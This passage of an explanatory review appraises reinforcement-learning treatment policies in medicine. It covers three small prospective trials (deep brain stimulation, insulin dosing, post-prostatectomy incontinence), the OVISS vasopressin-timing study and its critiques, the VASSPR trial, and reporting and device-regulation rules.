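A sudden change of this kind could come from a broken sensor, a new type of patient or a software update, and staff would have to find out which. If the policy is harmful but behaves consistently, its recommendations will not change, and the harm may show only in outcome data, which take longer to arrive. Even then, an increase in deaths might reflect sicker patients. Zhao proposes that a substantial change should trigger a review, a return to the previous system or a new prospective test. A hospital that keeps some comparable patients under standard care has a better chance of telling whether the policy caused the change.

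## What has testing with clinicians and patients shown?

Monitoring matters only once a policy is treating patients, and very few policies have reached that stage. Of the 50 studies in Frost and colleagues' review, 45 tested their policies only on past records, two used a simulator, and three ran a prospective trial with people.

Those three trials involved 36 people: four with Parkinson's disease, 16 with type 2 diabetes and 16 with incontinence after prostate surgery. None took place in intensive care, where most of the research is set, and none randomly assigned patients to the policy or to standard care. The count of three trials comes from one team's selection of the literature, so there may be others.

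### What each kind of test can show

The least risky prospective test is silent running, in which the software receives live patient data and calculates advice that nobody sees. This can expose practical faults that are not apparent in past records. For example, an archive may list a lactate result under the time of the blood draw, although the result reached the ward an hour later. Silent running also shows how often the policy disagrees with doctors. It cannot show what would have happened if they had followed the advice, because every outcome results from the doctors' decisions.

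In an experiment with clinicians, doctors see the software's advice for recorded or invented patients, and researchers measure whether their prescriptions change. In a supervised feasibility study, doctors receive the advice while treating real patients and can reject it. Such a study can show whether the software works on a ward, whether staff use it and whether serious harm is very common, but it is usually too small to rule out less common harm. If no serious event occurs among 16 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 17% (the one-sided 95% limit).

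A randomised trial compares similar patients treated with and without the policy's advice. A trial would need about 12,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%. The number also depends on how often the policy changes treatment. Lee and colleagues estimated that their diuretic policy would lower mortality by half a percentage point, and confirming this would take about 70,000 patients. A trial that enrolled only patients in the two states where the policy differed from most clinicians' choice would need about 3,600.

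### Do doctors change their prescriptions?

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressor doses for sepsis cases on a computer. Each doctor saw some cases without help, some with the doses other doctors had prescribed, some with an AI suggestion, and some with an AI suggestion and a simple explanation of which measurements had influenced it.

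The AI suggestions significantly changed the doses that doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase the suggestions' influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced them. Satisfaction questionnaires, which later studies often report, are therefore weak evidence of how a system affects treatment.

No patient received these doses, so the experiment cannot show whether the changes were improvements. It does show that the software influences doctors' final decisions. A doctor who would have given 0.2 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine and sees a recommendation of 0.6 may settle on 0.4. An evaluation from past records that assumes doctors either follow the policy or ignore it would not account for that dose.

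### The three trials at a glance

| | Parkinson's disease | Type 2 diabetes | Incontinence after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| People treated | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Decision | Strength of brain stimulation, every 2 seconds | Insulin doses | Exercise, drinking and toilet schedules |
| Duration | Sessions of 5–20 minutes at monthly visits | Up to 5 days | 3 months |
| Supervision | Clinical experts at every session | A doctor confirmed the doses twice a day | Clinicians reviewed uncertain recommendations |
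| Comparison | Standard stimulation in the same patients | First day against last day | Before against after |
| Main result | 20–55% less stimulation energy | Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L | Median leakage episodes fell from 7 to 4 a day |

### Brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through implanted electrodes to reduce tremor and slowness of movement. The devices US regulators had approved at the time of the study stimulated at a fixed strength, which drains the battery and can cause side effects such as impaired speech. In *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained policies to adjust the strength every two seconds.

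The patient's state was the last 20 seconds of a brain signal called beta amplitude, which tends to rise with the disease. At each step, the policy lost one point if the signal was above a threshold. It also lost up to 0.3 points for stimulation, in proportion to its strength. For example, half-strength stimulation scored −0.15 if the signal stayed below the threshold, while no stimulation scored −1 if the signal was above it. The policy could choose any strength from zero up to the setting the clinicians had chosen for that patient.

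Unlike hospital records, the training data included early sessions in which the team deliberately used random stimulation strengths between a minimum and the full setting. The patient's condition did not determine the strength in these sessions, so there was no confounding by severity. After each monthly visit, the team added the new sessions to that patient's data and retrained the policies or trained new ones. If a policy overestimated the benefit of weak stimulation, the next visit could expose the mistake and supply data to correct it. Researchers could not collect data on vasopressors in septic shock this way.

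Before each visit, Gao and colleagues used a learned patient model to estimate how the candidate policies would perform, then tested the most promising ones. They report that the estimates were accurate and ranked the policies well. Few studies in the field can check their estimates this way, because it requires treating patients with the policies. But the data included randomly chosen treatments, so the result is only weak evidence that such estimates would be accurate on ordinary hospital records.

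The learned policies used significantly less energy than standard stimulation in all four patients. Most comparisons of the brain signal, the speed of hand movements, tremor and patients' own ratings showed no significant difference, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the policies were about as effective as standard stimulation. The results don't establish this, because a small study can easily miss a real loss of benefit. To show that a treatment is no worse, researchers would first define the largest acceptable loss, then check that the confidence interval excludes it.

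Together, the four patients spent about 15 hours on learned policies, never for more than 20 minutes at a time. This shows that the controller can run on real patients under supervision, but not how well it would control symptoms over whole days at home.

### Insulin in a hospital ward

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, tested a system called RL-DITR in stages. They trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. It combines a learned patient model, which predicts blood sugar, with a policy trained using that model. Training also penalises doses that differ from those clinicians gave, which makes the policy cautious in a similar way to conservative methods. This penalty was probably important, because the patient model's predictions were off by an average of 2.1 mmol/L on test patients from the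 same hospitals.

The next stage compared the system with 15 doctors on 40 past patients. The system's doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for intermediate doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. In a blinded comparison at another hospital, experts preferred the system's plan to the treating doctor's in about 65% of cases. These tests measure how closely the system matches experts' judgment, which is useful if inexperienced doctors are to use it, but not what happens to patients.

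The system then ran on a live ward, where three endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its plans, and did so again after at least two weeks of using the system. The share of plans they adopted rose to 77.5% at the second review. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as growing trust. But trust can grow without the advice improving, and a doctor used to good advice may check the next recommendation less carefully.

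In the final stage, 16 patients received insulin according to the system for up to five days between June and October 2022. Doctors reviewed the recommended doses twice a day and adopted 90.2% of them. Mean blood sugar fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. Time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, while time below the range hardly changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had either severely low blood sugar or high blood sugar with ketosis, a dangerous build-up of acids.

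This trial is the most relevant of the three to drug dosing, but it had no control group. Blood sugar often improves in hospital, where patients eat standard meals and staff adjust their insulin every day. Wang and colleagues based their sample size on the assumption that treatment by clinicians would lower blood sugar by 2.5 mmol/L, and the system's patients improved by exactly that amount. This result is consistent with the system matching specialist care, but it is not evidence that the system was better.

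The safety result also reflects the work of both the system and its doctors, who rejected nearly 10% of the recommendations, possibly including the most dangerous ones. The trial excluded patients with diabetic emergencies or planned surgery, who are harder to treat. Wang and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and recommend a larger randomised one.

### An app that rewards exercise

In *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 16 men an app that adjusts pelvic floor exercises, drinking times and the intervals between toilet visits. Over three months, the men had fewer leakage episodes, and their median urine loss in a one-hour test fell from 8.5 g to 3.5 g. But all of them had undergone prostate surgery within the previous six months, 11 within three, and incontinence often improves during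 this period. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the app contributed.

The contribution of reinforcement learning is even less clear, because the app also uses XGBoost (a prediction method that combines many decision trees), fixed rules and adjustments by clinicians. The reinforcement learning reward depends on whether the patient completes the exercises and keeps using the app, with penalties for abrupt changes. Less leakage does not directly raise the reward, so it could be high for a man who did every exercise but leaked as much as before. Fan and colleagues chose this design for safety, because leakage responds slowly and varies widely between patients.

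The paper is inconsistent about how the app learns. It says that the app learns only from past data, without exploring on patients, but also that the app occasionally tries an option other than the one with the highest Q-value. The statistics also raise doubt. For two outcomes, the paper reports a z value of −5.56 on a test that compares each man before and after treatment. With 16 men, z cannot exceed 4 in either direction unless the calculation counted several measurements from the same man as independent.

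As a safeguard, the app sent three of the 16 cases to clinicians because its confidence was low. Fan and colleagues present the results as exploratory and do not report a count of adverse events.

### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

The most prominent recent claim for sepsis treatment comes from OVISS (Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock), published in *JAMA* in 2025. Kalimouttou and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to past patient records to find the best time to start vasopressin, a hormone that tightens blood vessels by a different route from norepinephrine. Doctors usually add vasopressin when norepinephrine alone is not enough, and guidelines suggest doing so when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25–0.50 µg/kg/min.

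Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime (2026) report in *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* that the learned policy started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 in clinical practice. For an 80 kg patient, those norepinephrine doses are 16 and about 30 µg/min.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use OVISS to show clinicians how to assess such studies. OVISS included more than 14,000 patients and projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73–0.91) if the model had guided the start of vasopressin. If mortality would otherwise be 33%, this would mean a mortality of about 28.5%, or 45 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Few treatments in septic shock have shown a benefit that large.

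OVISS had several strengths. It tested the policy on three external datasets, varied many of its assumptions and stated clearly that it was developing and validating a policy, not testing it in use. But its estimate is sensitive to hidden confounding. The E-value is only 1.46, and an even weaker unrecorded factor, with risk ratios of about 1.27, could extend the confidence interval to no effect. (Both figures use the square root of the odds ratio, the usual conversion when an outcome is common.) Murray and colleagues point out that the study did not capture antibiotic treatment or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection. A hospital that starts vasopressin early may also give antibiotics sooner, which could produce confounding of that size.

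The state included only 14 current measurements, not trends or earlier treatment. A patient whose norepinephrine dose has just risen from 0.05 to 0.20 could therefore have the same state as one whose dose has fallen from 0.40 to 0.20, although only the first is getting worse.

Another problem is the reward, which subtracted 20 points for death and added one point each time the norepinephrine dose decreased. Murray and colleagues warn that many small rewards can together outweigh the penalty for death. Ignoring discounting, 20 such decreases would cancel it. This matters particularly for vasopressin because trials have shown that it reduces the need for norepinephrine, so a policy could earn points by starting it early even if it had no effect on survival. Murray and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a reward in which these smaller gains can never exceed the penalty for death.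 They also criticise the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison, one of which started vasopressin only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min. A fairer rule would start it at 0.25 µg/kg/min.

### How OVISS compares with earlier trials

Vasopressin has looked less beneficial in randomised trials. *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock* summarises the results of *VASST*, which compared norepinephrine alone with norepinephrine plus vasopressin in 778 patients and found no overall survival benefit from adding vasopressin. Among patients with less severe shock, who needed less than 15 µg of norepinephrine per minute, 28-day mortality was 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without it (p = 0.05).

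This subgroup result does not show that starting vasopressin earlier helps, although it seems to support OVISS. The 15 µg per minute threshold is about 0.19 µg/kg/min for an 80 kg patient, close to the norepinephrine dose at which the learned policy would start vasopressin. But VASST divided patients by how ill they were when they entered the trial, rather than randomly assigning similar patients to earlier or later vasopressin. Less severely ill patients may respond better to the drug even if giving it earlier to sicker patients makes no difference. The difference could also be due to chance, since it appeared in one subgroup of a trial with no overall effect.

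Another trial, VANISH, started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.16 µg/kg/min, even lower than the OVISS policy's median. Hiroto and colleagues report that the trial found no significant difference in mortality, although vasopressin may have reduced the need for dialysis and similar kidney support. A pooled analysis of individual patients' data also found no overall survival benefit.

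Murray and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with a relative risk of death of 0.95 (95% interval 0.87–1.04). At a baseline mortality of 33%, the OVISS odds ratio converts to a relative risk of about 0.86, just outside that interval. The two figures measure different effects, because most of the trials in the meta-analysis compared vasopressin with other treatment, whereas OVISS compared different decisions about when to start it. Vasopressin could have little average benefit and still help patients who receive it at the right time. But the trials are a reason to expect a smaller effect than OVISS projected.

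### What VASSPR can settle

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes VASSPR, a randomised trial in Utah and Idaho that directly tests when to start vasopressin. Under one strategy, nurses start it when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Under the other, they wait until that dose reaches 0.4 µg/kg/min. The vasopressin dose is the same in both, and the main outcome is death from any cause within 28 days.

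The trial assigns thresholds to whole hospitals. Each of the 13 began with a randomly chosen threshold and switched every month. A patient's threshold therefore depends on the hospital and the month in which treatment for shock began, not on how ill the patient looks to the doctor. This removes the main source of confounding in OVISS. Because the hospitals switch often, each serves as its own comparison, and seasonal changes affect both strategies about equally.

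Doctors can depart from the assigned threshold when they think a patient needs something else. The main analysis still counts every patient in their assigned group, which keeps the comparison fair but can make a real effect look smaller. If 20% of patients in each group received the other group's strategy, a true difference of 5.4 percentage points would appear as about 3.2.

Peltan and colleagues expected about 2,050 patients and calculated an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. About 600 of them would never reach even the lower threshold, so the strategies could not affect them, and mortality among the rest would have to fall by more than seven percentage points to produce the overall difference. With the same number of patients, the chance of detecting a fall to 28.5%, the size of effect that OVISS projected, would be about 60%. The trial later extended enrolment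 by about two months, to the end of July 2025, which should slightly improve the chance of detecting an effect. In January 2025, an independent board reviewed the data from the first eight months and recommended that the trial continue unchanged.

VASSPR tests starting vasopressin earlier, not the policy learned in OVISS. That policy uses 14 measurements to decide when each patient should start, while VASSPR uses one of two fixed thresholds for each patient. A benefit from the lower threshold would support the policy's general advice to start earlier, but hospitals could adopt that threshold without any software. If the lower threshold made no difference, the policy might still be right about particular patients, though the case for it would be weaker. Testing whether the learned policy adds anything would require a trial that compares it with a good fixed rule, such as starting vasopressin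 at a threshold of 0.20 or 0.25 µg/kg/min.

### Reporting guidance and device rules

Reporting guidelines set out what researchers should disclose at each stage. OVISS followed TRIPOD-AI, which covers prediction models, and Wang and colleagues completed the CONSORT-AI checklist, which covers clinical trials of AI systems. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers the stage between them, when a decision-support system first influences the care of a small number of patients. Researchers using it should describe the intended users, how the system fitted into care, how often users followed its advice, any changes to the system during the study, and errors and harms.

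Of the three small trials, the diabetes trial had a 90.2% adoption rate, which shows that patients mostly received the treatment the system proposed. Symptoms improved in the incontinence study, but without a count of adverse events, this doesn't show that the treatment was safe. The brain-stimulation policies changed between visits, so readers need to know which version produced each result.

Reporting guidelines are not legal requirements, and following them does not authorise a hospital to use a system. In the United States, Gao and colleagues needed an investigational device exemption, which permits a study of a device that regulators have not approved for that use. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that only advises clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images or signals,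 and it must let clinicians review the basis for each recommendation so that they need not rely primarily on the software. A decision tree that a doctor can read would meet the second condition more easily than a neural network that displays only a dose.

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, classifies software by the harm that could follow from the decisions it informs. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that recommends vasopressor doses would probably fall into class III. The regulation generally requires a clinical investigation for that class, so estimates from past records alone would usually not be enough.

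Retraining complicates approval because a new version may recommend different treatments from the version tested in a trial. Since 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to seek advance approval of a plan for specified changes to a device. A manufacturer's plan could describe how it would retrain a dosing policy and which tests each new version must pass before it is used on patients.
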